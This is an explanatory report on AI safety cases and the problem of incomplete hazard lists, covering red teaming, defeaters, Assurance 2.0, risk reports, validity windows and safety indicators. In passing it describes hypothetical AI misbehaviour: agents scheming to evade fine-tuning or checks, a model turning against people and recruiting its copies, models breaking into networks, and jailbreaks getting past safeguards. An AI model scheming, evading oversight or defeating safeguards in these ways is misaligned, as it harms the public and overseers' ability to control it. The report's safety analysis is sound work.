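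*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers to a single query. Taking 500 ordinary samples will miss a harmful answer about 95% of the time if its probability is 1 in 10,000. The method instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and corrects for the difference. It can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The estimate could still be too low if the original model gives some kinds of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely produces.

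Both methods improve on reporting that a test found nothing but, like forecasts of capabilities, they cover only what somebody has already listed. Jones, Tong and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use. They generated their test queries by giving a language model a standard instruction, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will soon ask different questions.

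### Open-ended red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In open-ended red teaming, the attackers look for any harmful behavior instead of testing for listed ones, so their results can provide evidence about the residual class. If they record every session and classify each failure, a developer can apply Good-Turing estimation to the records.

The records can also guide the search. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* presents an algorithm for finding as many different interesting items as possible by querying several sources. It estimates the chance that each source will return something new, and uses these estimates to choose the next source. For a red team, the sources might be different attack programs. If one program has produced 12 types of failure exactly once in 500 sessions and another has produced only two such types, the first is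 the better choice for the next session. Jones, Tong and colleagues found that their forecasts could similarly help divide computing power more efficiently among the language models that generate attacks.

A good attacker's sessions make a poor random sample. An attacker who finds a new weakness will probably exploit it again, so fewer failures are seen only once and the estimate comes out too low. Rewarding attackers for novelty makes it too high. A developer could avoid both problems by letting the red team search however it likes, then running a separate batch of sessions by a fixed procedure and using only those for the estimate.

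False alarms also distort the count. Pasman and Rogers report in *HAZOP* that reviewers judged only about 10% to 30% of the scenarios from one automated HAZOP program correct and useful. Spurious failures tend to appear only once each, so if an AI red team produced them at a similar rate and nobody checked, the estimated chance of a new failure would be far too high.

### What an estimate can support

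A high estimate of missed hazards is more informative than a low one. If two teams looked for the same things but their lists barely overlap, or if new kinds of failure keep turning up, the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete and the developer should keep searching. A low estimate might mean that the list is nearly complete, that the teams share a blind spot, or that the tests never reached the dangerous conditions.

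A developer can still turn a low estimate into a bound with a suitable test. Suppose it finalizes its list of failures, then runs 3,000 fresh sessions chosen at random from real use and finds no type of failure missing from the list. By the rule of thumb for road tests, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such sessions would show an unlisted failure. This bound is useful for a customer service chatbot, whose unlisted failures will mostly be minor.

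The same approach is impractical for catastrophes. To support Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year from experience alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe, with the same system and the same kinds of use throughout. A bound from a few thousand sessions also doesn't cover capabilities the model gains later. If the developer gives the chatbot access to customers' bank accounts the following week, the bound from the 3,000 sessions no longer applies, because the system has changed.

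## Searching for reasons the argument could be wrong

A reviewer can challenge a chatbot's safety case without naming a new hazard, for example by objecting that the chatbot has changed since it was tested. Safety engineers call this kind of objection a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Safety case authors who can't be sure they have listed every hazard can still search for defeaters and address the ones they find.

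Suppose a developer claims that its model can't break into company networks, and cites a low score on a set of hacking exercises. There are three kinds of defeater:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. For example, a customer's logs might show that the model has already broken into a network.
- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The testers might have used poor scaffolding, so that the score understates the model's skill.
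- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is accurate. The exercises might have been short puzzles, which reveal little about a long attack.

If a reviewer can name a hazard missing from the list, it is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the system is unsafe. A reviewer who only suspects that something is missing has an undercutting defeater, because the system may still be safe but addressing the listed hazards is no longer enough to show it.

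### Removing doubts one at a time

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, built a method called eliminative argumentation around defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. Their *Eliminative Induction* starts from the problem that engineers have no agreed way to explain how much confidence a safety case deserves. Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". In this method, evidence supports a claim indirectly, by eliminating a reason to doubt it.

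Using an eliminative argument changes which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose a developer has successfully tested an off switch ten times. To build an eliminative argument, the developer would ask what could stop the switch from working in an emergency. The operator might hesitate, the network might be down, or a copy of the model might be running somewhere else. Ten more tests of the same kind would resolve none of these doubts, but an unannounced drill could resolve the one about the operator.

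Reporting 70% confidence after removing seven of ten identified doubts would be misleading, because some doubts matter much more than others. Suppose that each of the seven had a 1% chance of being right, each of the other three has a 20% chance, and all ten are independent. Removing the seven lowers the chance that at least one doubt is right only from 52% to 49%, whereas removing the other three instead would lower it to 7%.

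Nobody knows the total number of doubts either. If a reviewer finds an eleventh doubt, the score drops from 7 out of 10 to 7 out of 11, even though the argument was just as weak before. A team could therefore protect its score by not looking for more doubts.

Even a mathematical proof leaves doubts to remove, and the Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) applies the same scheme to proofs. For example, Rushby's proof about the paired controllers does not rule out radiation disrupting both at once.

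Eliminative induction has had some industrial use. BlackBerry QNX used it for its 2018 certification, and it let the company's engineers question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. The company had already written six assurance cases (safety cases or similar arguments about other properties) for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. It concluded that the new case appeared to be more honest, though this is a company's judgment of its own work on one product.

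### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for defeaters part of a broader method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They wrote that assurance cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems, but that they had seen such cases "floundering" with autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

The author first builds a positive case. Each step has a side-claim, similar to Adelard's side-warrants, that states when the support below that step is enough. For instance, if the evidence is a successful test of an emergency shutdown, the side-claim might be that the test was representative of a real emergency.

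The author and reviewers then build a negative case by looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes doing this with counterclaims and counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. They can set aside a defeater if investigation refutes it, but if investigation confirms it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until they refute the defeater or the developer makes the change, the claim it challenges and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported.

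Finally, the author records any residual doubts, and someone must assess and accept the risk from each. The standard for the finished case is that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". This allows minor doubts. If a monitoring system might take 25 hours to detect an attack instead of 24, a decision-maker could reasonably note the doubt and approve the system anyway.

### Challenges and confidence in GSN

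The 2021 version of the GSN standard added two ways to show doubts in a diagram, including the dialectic extension. This extension lets a reviewer draw a dashed arrow from a counterclaim or counter-evidence to the element, link between elements, or other challenge it disputes. A cross marks whatever the challenge defeats.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats the step from several goals to the goal they support as indivisible. A reviewer who doubts that the lower goals are sufficient therefore has to challenge the strategy, or add one to challenge if the diagram has none. On the factory press diagram, a reviewer could challenge "Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards" with the claim that a broken tool can hit somebody across the room. An author could otherwise delete strategies without breaking the argument, but here they give reviewers a place to record doubts about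 completeness.

The other addition is a small black square that refers the reader to a separate confidence argument. One of the standard's illustrations has a square on the link between "Argument over all hazards" and "Hazard list". The press argument could use a square in the same way for C4, with a confidence argument explaining why the list is fit for its purpose. According to *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends submitting a separate confidence argument.

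GSN is less strict than Assurance 2.0 about how defeating a goal affects the claim it supports. The Working Group leaves this to expert judgment and gives an example in which three goals support a claim, one of them about experience in the field. If a challenge defeats that goal, the claim can survive with weaker support. This makes sense when the goals are separate reasons for believing the same thing, but it would be dangerous in a hazard-directed argument, because good protection against the plunger doesn't make up for an unguarded drive belt.

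### A trial on cyberattacks

Steve Barrett, who later led the review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, and five colleagues tried out Assurance 2.0 in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They applied it to a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template divides this claim into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues proposed monitoring for novel attacks after release.

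Barrett's team expanded this branch with invented details. One claim is that the developer can take its AI offline within seven days, with one day to detect a novel attack, five to update the safety case, and one to shut the AI down. The team infers that a novel AI-enabled attack won't cause more than $1 billion in losses within seven days of its detection, because no past novel attack has. The branch is a rare attempt to argue about a residual class, at least for one type of harm.

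The team raised two defeaters for the seven-day claim. Attackers have sometimes gone undetected for many weeks, and managers under pressure to keep a system running may not follow the shutdown procedure. A developer could address the first problem by reducing the model's ability to create novel attacks, and the second by giving an independent authority control over shutdowns. The team also noted that the argument considers only financial harm. Another objection is that switching off the AI wouldn't stop malware it had already released.

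They then tried to calculate confidence in the seven-day claim, which depends on seven elements: three items of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that there are no delays between the three activities. If the elements are independent and each has probability *p*, the claim has probability *p* to the power 7, so *p* has to be about 99.3% for the claim to reach 95%. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, the claim's probability was only 17%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each element and subtracts the total from 100%, gave zero.

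A full safety case is much larger than this. If it had a hundred independent elements, each 99.3% certain, the overall confidence would be about 50%. Deleting any uncertain branch also raises the result, so an author who ignores a hazard would get a higher score than one who addresses it and is 99% sure of the solution. Barrett's team noticed that more thorough cases tend to score lower, and they agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are useful for comparing versions of an argument but not as absolute measures of confidence. Even a comparison could mislead if one version covers more hazards than the other.

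Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers too. The team cites interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively.

To estimate the probabilities of defeaters, the team asked 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as experts in 40 roles and revise their answers over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel then gave seven of the template's eight defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of being right, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes to get around fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure ten times produced similar answers, but this doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because copies of one model probably make the same mistakes.

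### Generating and recording defeaters

Language models can also write defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 that Viger and colleagues had generated in 2024. These defeaters concerned two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it specified the flaw, the part of the argument affected, and the reason for concern.

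The experts gave most of the reasons full marks but often disagreed about which ones deserved them. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons for the cruise control defeaters, the experts gave the same score 56% of the time, compared with about 57% expected by chance. Two people who both give mostly full marks will often agree by accident, which makes this result look worse than it otherwise might.

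Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This could save reviewers time, but the software learned from defeaters that the experts had agreed on, so it may be less reliable on those that people disagree about. One of its quality measures, "completeness", is whether a defeater specifies all three of its parts. Neither this nor the experts' scores measure what share of an argument's flaws the language model found.

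Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Graydon's warning that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. A language model can easily write that a car's sensor might fail, but somebody has to study the sensor and the rest of the car to find out whether the failure would matter.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for documenting defeaters. A card records who raised the doubt, how they found it, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, and what anyone has done about it. It also records the remaining risk and the events that should prompt another look. The paper's example is a small drone whose safety case claims that it can fly in the current wind. That claim might be false if the wind is more turbulent higher up.

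For an AI model, a card might record the concern that a customer could build better scaffolding than the testers did, and require a new assessment whenever someone publishes a much better scaffold. The developer could then respond to a change that it expected in general but couldn't predict in detail. However, a card can't record a concern that nobody has raised. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems and present the results only as evidence that the approach is feasible.

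### When the list of doubts is incomplete

Dealing with every defeater on record shows that the argument is sound only if the record contains every defeater that matters. This is the closed-world assumption applied to doubts instead of hazards. Goodenough makes the requirement explicit by describing an eliminative argument as one that "identifies all sources of doubt". For an open-ended AI system, finding every source of doubt is at least as hard as listing every hazard, since each unlisted hazard is also a reason to doubt the argument.

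A confidence argument has the same problem. The GSN standard's insulin pump example uses the strategy "Argument over identified residual assurance deficits". It covers the possibilities that the design document might be the wrong version, that a word processor might have corrupted it, and that a patient might have altered the pump. The argument covers only identified deficits, just as the argument for the press covers only identified hazards. An author could add an argument that the search for deficits was thorough, but that argument would have possible defeaters of its own.

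Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the opacity of frontier AI, its open-endedness and the range of actions it can take make it hard to claim that any safety analysis is complete. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* quotes the passage.

A search for defeaters can still find flaws that the author of a hazard list would miss, because the people searching are trying to refute the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes several rounds of searching. The team first criticises its own work, for instance by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't help write the case then look for more problems, and outsiders do the same after them. The paper compares the process to a trial, in which the opposing biases of prosecution and defence help the court reach an accurate verdict. It also cites an outside review of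 a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

Reviewing a safety case is only partly like a trial, because a court can compel people to produce evidence, whereas outside reviewers of an AI system often see only what the developer gives them. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found routes to harm that it did not cover, but they had to guess at some of Google's defenses. A developer could test its reviewers by planting known flaws in a draft and counting how many they find, but the planted flaws would all be of kinds that somebody had already thought of.

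The author can also record the doubt about completeness and leave it unresolved. In GSN, the author might challenge the main strategy on the grounds that the system may have a serious hazard that isn't on the list. The standard allows such defeaters to remain in a finished diagram as accepted residual doubts, so a decision-maker would see the doubt next to the argument it affects.

Under Assurance 2.0, someone would have to assess the risk from this doubt before accepting it. Barrett's team faced the same problem with novel cyberattacks. They supposed monitoring might detect some too late, but couldn't estimate the harm without knowing what the attacks would be. They suggested relying more on resilience, so that the damage stays tolerable whatever the cause.

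A decision-maker could probably accept doubt about unlisted hazards without much analysis if the system were a chatbot that recommends films. But for a frontier model with a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years, the chance of an unlisted hazard could easily change the decision. In that case, the doubt is too serious to count as residual under Assurance 2.0, and the claim that the model meets the limit remains unsupported. On a strict reading of the method, the safety case's author therefore could not claim completeness merely because the search had stopped finding problems.

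### Risk reports instead of safety cases

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* that writing a safety case encourages researchers to look for reasons why a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse because an AI company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case, and would face pressure to make itself look good. He also doubts that companies' safety cases will adequately address the risks that worry him most.

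Greenblatt proposes that companies publish risk reports. A report would collect the evidence about current and near-future catastrophic risk, including security incidents, misbehavior by models, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Independent experts would review it and check that the company hadn't removed anything important. The report wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

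A missing hazard does less damage to a report like this, because it doesn't claim to list every risk. But somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and a reader who finds no alarming evidence may make the closed-world assumption themselves and infer that the model is safe.

Greenblatt considers a related objection. If evidence is scarce, a developer that has to write a safety case must admit that it can't show the model is safe, which sounds like a reason to pause. In a risk report based on the same evidence, the developer might say only that there is no compelling sign of danger, and that sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof and should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe. But he expects that emphasizing safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their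 flaws wouldn't be enough to stop developers from continuing.

Safety engineers reply that Greenblatt is describing bad practice. Feakins and colleagues write that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what he wants. They see his criticism as echoing a long-running debate in their field about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from York researchers, likewise describes the use of safety cases as a shared way of thinking about safety that goes beyond producing a document.

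This reply doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about incentives. Nimrod's safety case was written under an established military system, and Haddon-Cave (2017) said the system had produced a culture of paper safety "at the expense of real safety". The faults he listed included assuming safety in advance and auditing only the process. If an organisation with long experience of safety cases could fail in this way, an AI company under heavy commercial pressure could too.

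Haddon-Cave's review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". Feakins and colleagues object to a more recent proposal that AI developers write risk cases alongside safety cases, noting that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected the idea. A new name might also change little; one reader of Greenblatt's essay doubted that calling the document a risk report would make its writers much more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

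Writing a safety case can also help researchers discover risks. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* reports that Joshua Clymer, who works on safety cases for AI, thought most of their value would come from clearer thinking. Working on them had led him to consider problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, such as a model that occasionally turns against people and then persuades its other copies to do the same. He concluded that developers might need varied models that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Even so, he thought risk reports were the better approach in the near term, partly because safety cases take more work and are less likely to win political support.

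The two approaches are compatible. Greenblatt suggests that a developer could include a safety case in its risk report and have reviewers criticise it there. Reviewers who thought the list of hazards was incomplete could say so even if they couldn't name what was missing, and the developer couldn't leave that objection out of the published report just because it had no answer.

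## Limiting what the argument covers and revising it over time

A developer that can't show its list of hazards is complete can make a narrower claim. If the claim covers few enough situations over a short enough time, a complete list may become believable. Makers of automated vehicles do this by defining an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. A domain might cover certain streets in one city at up to 40 miles an hour, but not in snow. The safety case has to address only the hazards of driving in those conditions.

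*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an aircraft that steers itself along the centreline of a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors. One scenario covers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility and no crosswind. Even within these limits, Denney and Pai show only two of the many events that could send the aircraft off course: a controller fault and hidden runway markings. A narrow domain leaves fewer hazards to list, but somebody still has to check the list.

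The safety case also needs a claim that the vehicle will stay inside its domain, or stop safely if conditions change. Instruments can measure speed, wind and water on a runway, so operators can check this claim continuously.

### Fixing the conditions for an AI model

AI developers can set similar limits. In the safety case that Barrett and colleagues drafted for a fictional robotics company, the claim about code checks applies to one model version, one scaffold and one set of permissions. If the company changes any of them, it has to repeat its tests. Until the new combination passes, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product. A developer could also limit who uses a model, where and for how long. The table gives invented examples of how each limit might fail.

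| What the claim fixes | How someone might break the limit |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model but keeps its name |
| Scaffold and tools | The model writes a new tool for itself |
| Permissions | An engineer grants extra access for one job and forgets to remove it |
| Users | A criminal steals an employee's account |
| Setting | A clinic uses a tool that the developer tested only as a study aid |
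| Period | Staff keep using the model after the claim expires |

A domain that depends on users' good intentions is much harder to enforce than one that depends on access. Software can check a version number or a list of permissions, but it can't directly measure a user's purpose, because a student and a criminal may ask the same question.

Fixing the version also assumes that the model stays the same between updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that current models don't learn from the people who use them, so an evaluation remains valid until the developer releases the next update. If a model kept learning from its users, it might behave differently within days of passing the tests.

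### Setting a validity window

A validity window is the period and conditions within which a safety case is said to hold. A developer could set its length from the rate at which a dangerous capability is growing. If the capability is now at level *c*, becomes dangerous at level *T*, and doubles every *d* months, then

time to threshold = *d* × log₂(*T*/*c*)

Suppose the capability is at half its threshold and doubles every four months. It will reach the threshold in four months, so the window has to be shorter than that even before the developer adds a margin. The next table uses the same doubling time and adds two margins, one for tests that understate the capability and one for the month the developer might take to restrict the system.

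| Measured level, as a share of the threshold | Time to threshold | If the true level is 50% higher | Keeping one month to respond as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 12 months | 9.7 months | 8.7 months |
| One-quarter | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4.7 months |
| One-half | 4 months | 1.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Three-quarters | 1.7 months | Already past it | None |

At half the threshold, ordinary margins shorten the window from four months to about three weeks. A developer who wants a useful window therefore has to start while the capability is far below the dangerous level.

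The calculation requires a scale on which "half" is meaningful. Task length is such a scale, but most dangerous capabilities don't have one. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's success on one of four stealth challenges doesn't mean it is a quarter of the way to dangerous stealth. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but if the claim covers whatever model a company currently sells, the capability can jump when the company releases a new one. If the claim covers a fixed version, growth comes mainly from better prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning, so a rate measured across successive models may not apply.

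The robotics company's safety case covers a three-month window. Barrett and colleagues raise the objection that a test on the first day gives little evidence about a version of the agent that arrives a month later. They reply that the company has to keep the claim current by repeating its tests after each change. This deals with changes the company knows about, but not with an ability the original tests missed or a new prompting technique an employee finds online.

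The window also doesn't limit how long the harm can last. Robots may run the agent's code for years after the company stops using the agent. Barrett and colleagues accept that shutting the agent down is not enough. Their case adds checks before any code goes into a product, physical limits on the robots, and an audit of products already sold if the company finds the agent was scheming. They count whatever gets past these measures as residual risk.

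Anthropic's experience suggests that companies find it hard to keep to short testing intervals. The October 2024 entry in the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes problems with a three-month interval and a margin based on a sixfold increase in scale. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and its methods didn't allow confident predictions about the margin. It extended the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush. This is a reasonable way to get better tests, but the company didn't base the change on how fast capabilities were growing.

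A claim about named models can also become outdated before anyone finishes reviewing it. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. The review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, notes that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. The claims might still have been true of the older models, but they couldn't support a decision about the new one.

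Some assessments make no predictions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. A claim about a past month is easier to support than one about the next three months, but someone deciding whether to keep an agent running in April has to assume that April will resemble March.

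### What narrow limits cost

Companies sell general-purpose models partly because customers can use them for work the developer never considered. A developer that permits only named uses gives up much of that value. If it permits every use but limits the safety case to named ones, the safety case won't cover most of the model's use.

Customers could fill some of the gap with their own safety cases. A hospital, for example, knows its staff, patients and software far better than the model's developer does, but it usually can't inspect the model's training or run the most demanding tests. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, which each customer could build on. They note that developers don't currently offer one.

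The developer would face the difficulty Rushby described of guessing what its customers will connect the model to. Some hazards also belong to no single customer, such as theft of the model or its use by people who would never write a safety case.

### Connecting the argument to measurements

A developer can also keep revising the safety case for as long as the system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed this for aviation. Denney and Pai later described the central idea as connecting safety monitoring to changes in the argument, so that a worrying measurement would lead someone to revise the claim it affected.

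Under the older approach, engineers build enough confidence during design to approve a system and don't expect to change the argument often. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that if experience in service forces a change, the argument was invalid from the start. That is often logically true, but a developer who sees every revision as an admission of failure has a reason to avoid revising the argument.

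UL 4600, an American standard for the safety of autonomous vehicles, includes this kind of measurement. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its "safety performance indicators" measure how safe the vehicle is. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, propose that each indicator must have three things:

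- a measured quantity, such as the share of pedestrians that one camera misses
- a threshold that the quantity must not cross
- a claim in the safety case that is false if the quantity crosses it

A 1% miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because whether it is acceptable depends on the car's other sensors. The smoothness of a car's cornering is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. Koopman and Kane write that crossing a threshold means the argument has a problem, perhaps because its author forgot a reason the claim might be false. An indicator can therefore reveal an unlisted hazard if that hazard affects something the developer already measures.

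An AI developer could use the same method. Suppose a safety case claims that a model can't complete a 32-step attack on a company network.

1. *Choose an indicator.* Each month, testers run 50 attempts with the best scaffold they can find. The threshold is an average of 12 completed steps.
2. *Reopen the argument.* If the average rises above 12, the claim and every claim that depends on it lose their support, even if no attempt has succeeded.
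3. *Restrict the system.* Somebody with the authority to do so removes the model's access to networks until the developer has repaired the argument.
4. *Revise the list.* If investigators find that the model used an unforeseen method, they add it to the hazard list and look for similar ones.

Incident reports can start the same process. AISI's example is a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) posted on social media. The response team could consult the safety case to see whether existing safeguards are sufficient. If the case doesn't cover that kind of jailbreak, the incident has revealed an omission.

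The aviation and automotive industries have more experience with these methods than the frontier AI industry does. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed, as a question for further research, when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment.

### Whether the warning comes before the harm

Denney and Pai set a target of no more than one runway overrun per million taxi operations. They turn it into an indicator by counting the overruns in a million operations. If the count is two, the aircraft has missed its target, but both overruns have already happened. Engineers call this a lagging indicator because it measures harm that has occurred.

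Rare events are also hard to interpret. Koopman and Kane describe a fleet that is allowed one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres. A single incident doesn't show that the safety case is wrong, since it may be the allowed one. If the true rate were twice the limit, the fleet would still have about a 41% chance of recording at most one incident in its first 100 million kilometres.

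A leading indicator measures something that happens before the harm. For the aircraft, Denney and Pai count how often the neural network fails to disengage when it should. This can happen many times without an accident, so a rising count can give early warning. But someone has to know that a failure to disengage can lead to an overrun, so the hazard must already be on the list.

A developer therefore has to choose between early warning and broad coverage. A narrow indicator, such as the number of completed attack steps, can give early warning of one listed hazard. A broad indicator, such as the number of customers injured for any reason, can also detect unlisted hazards, but only after they injure someone. Using both makes sense for a product that fails often and mostly in minor ways. But if a hazard could kill thousands of people the first time it occurs, the broad indicator would detect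 it too late to prevent those deaths.

A lack of accidents can also encourage people to take more risk. Denney and Pai discuss "practical drift", in which staff gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. For example, an airport might let aircraft wait longer before disengaging a doubtful sensor, to get more planes across the runway. If no accident follows, the relaxed rule starts to look safe. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with speeding traffic, which usually causes no crash but still raises the risk.

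METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its capabilities. This evidence is relevant, but Anthropic could only get it by releasing the model.

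Even a safeguard against a well-understood hazard can fail unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had already listed biological weapons as a hazard and built filters to address them. An indicator comparing the number of chats with the number of filtered chats could have revealed the gap within days. If a company can miss the failure of a known safeguard for eleven months, it shouldn't assume that it would quickly notice a hazard it had never considered.

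### Safeguards that don't depend on the hazard

A safeguard that works whatever goes wrong reduces the need for an early warning. The fictional robotics company uses hardware to limit what its robots can physically do, and the AI agent's code can't override those limits. The agent also can't change safety-critical settings, and a separate system monitors the robot. If the force limit is low enough, a robot arm can't crush anyone, whether the bad code came from a scheming agent, an honest mistake or a cause nobody thought of.

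In a 2017 keynote, Koopman proposed a similar approach for autonomous vehicles. The safety argument would rest on a "safety envelope", a boundary around the states in which the vehicle is safe, instead of on showing that the driving software is always correct. Conventional software can check the boundary, and the vehicle takes an emergency action if it leaves the envelope. An AI agent could also have an envelope, such as a daily spending limit or a short list of computers it may contact.

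These safeguards cover causes that nobody listed, but only for the kinds of harm they were built to prevent. A robot's force limit doesn't stop the agent from misusing the company's money or weakening a contract. Barrett and colleagues need a separate branch of the argument for harm that doesn't pass through the robot's code. It is also hard to define an envelope for advice, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can use the same permissions.

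Staged release limits the damage by exposing fewer people at first. It works best for failures that are fairly common. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of a serious failure in each session, and the developer starts with 10,000 sessions a day. After two weeks, the chance that the failure has occurred is only about 13%. If the developer then expands to a million sessions a day, the failure will occur about once a day. The early users may also be unusually careful or well-intentioned, in which case the first stage provides little evidence about attackers.

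*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. A pause protects the public from hazards that depend on wide access, whether or not the safety case lists them. It protects much less against hazards inside the company, where staff may already be using the model.

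### The York group's whole-system argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and five York colleagues, addresses the gap between a model and its setting directly. They observe that most work on frontier AI safety cases examines dangerous capabilities apart from any particular deployment. Their alternative is meant to be balanced (it weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness), integrated (it connects the technical and social parts) and grounded in established safety practice. It has four linked arguments:

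- An *ethics argument* justifies the trade-offs between safety and other values.
- A *system safety argument* covers the hazards of the whole system that contains the AI, and the measures against them.
- An argument for a *purpose-specific model* covers AI trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians.
- An argument for a *general-purpose model* covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

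One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. It could endanger a patient who already has high blood pressure by recommending a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors can identify this hazard from their knowledge of patients, and engineers can then penalise the model for such recommendations during training. A team that tested only the model's general medical knowledge might miss the hazard.

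This structure helps cover more hazards because people who know the setting can identify ones that the model's developer wouldn't think of. It also defines how each customer's argument uses the developer's evidence about capabilities. But the fourth argument still depends on which capabilities the developer has examined. If a general-purpose model has a skill the developer didn't list, every system built on it has the same gap, however well each customer understands its own setting.

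### What rules and company frameworks require

Companies use the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks from their models, starting from broad categories such as harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights.

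The second duty means a developer can't treat the four named risks as a complete list. Starting from types of harm has the same advantage as splitting a claim by kind of loss, but the code can only require a reasonable search for other risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as the current version on December 2. It names four areas as a minimum: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. In each risk report, Anthropic must also state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Readers can then criticise the criteria as well as the list, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to show that the criteria would identify every serious risk.

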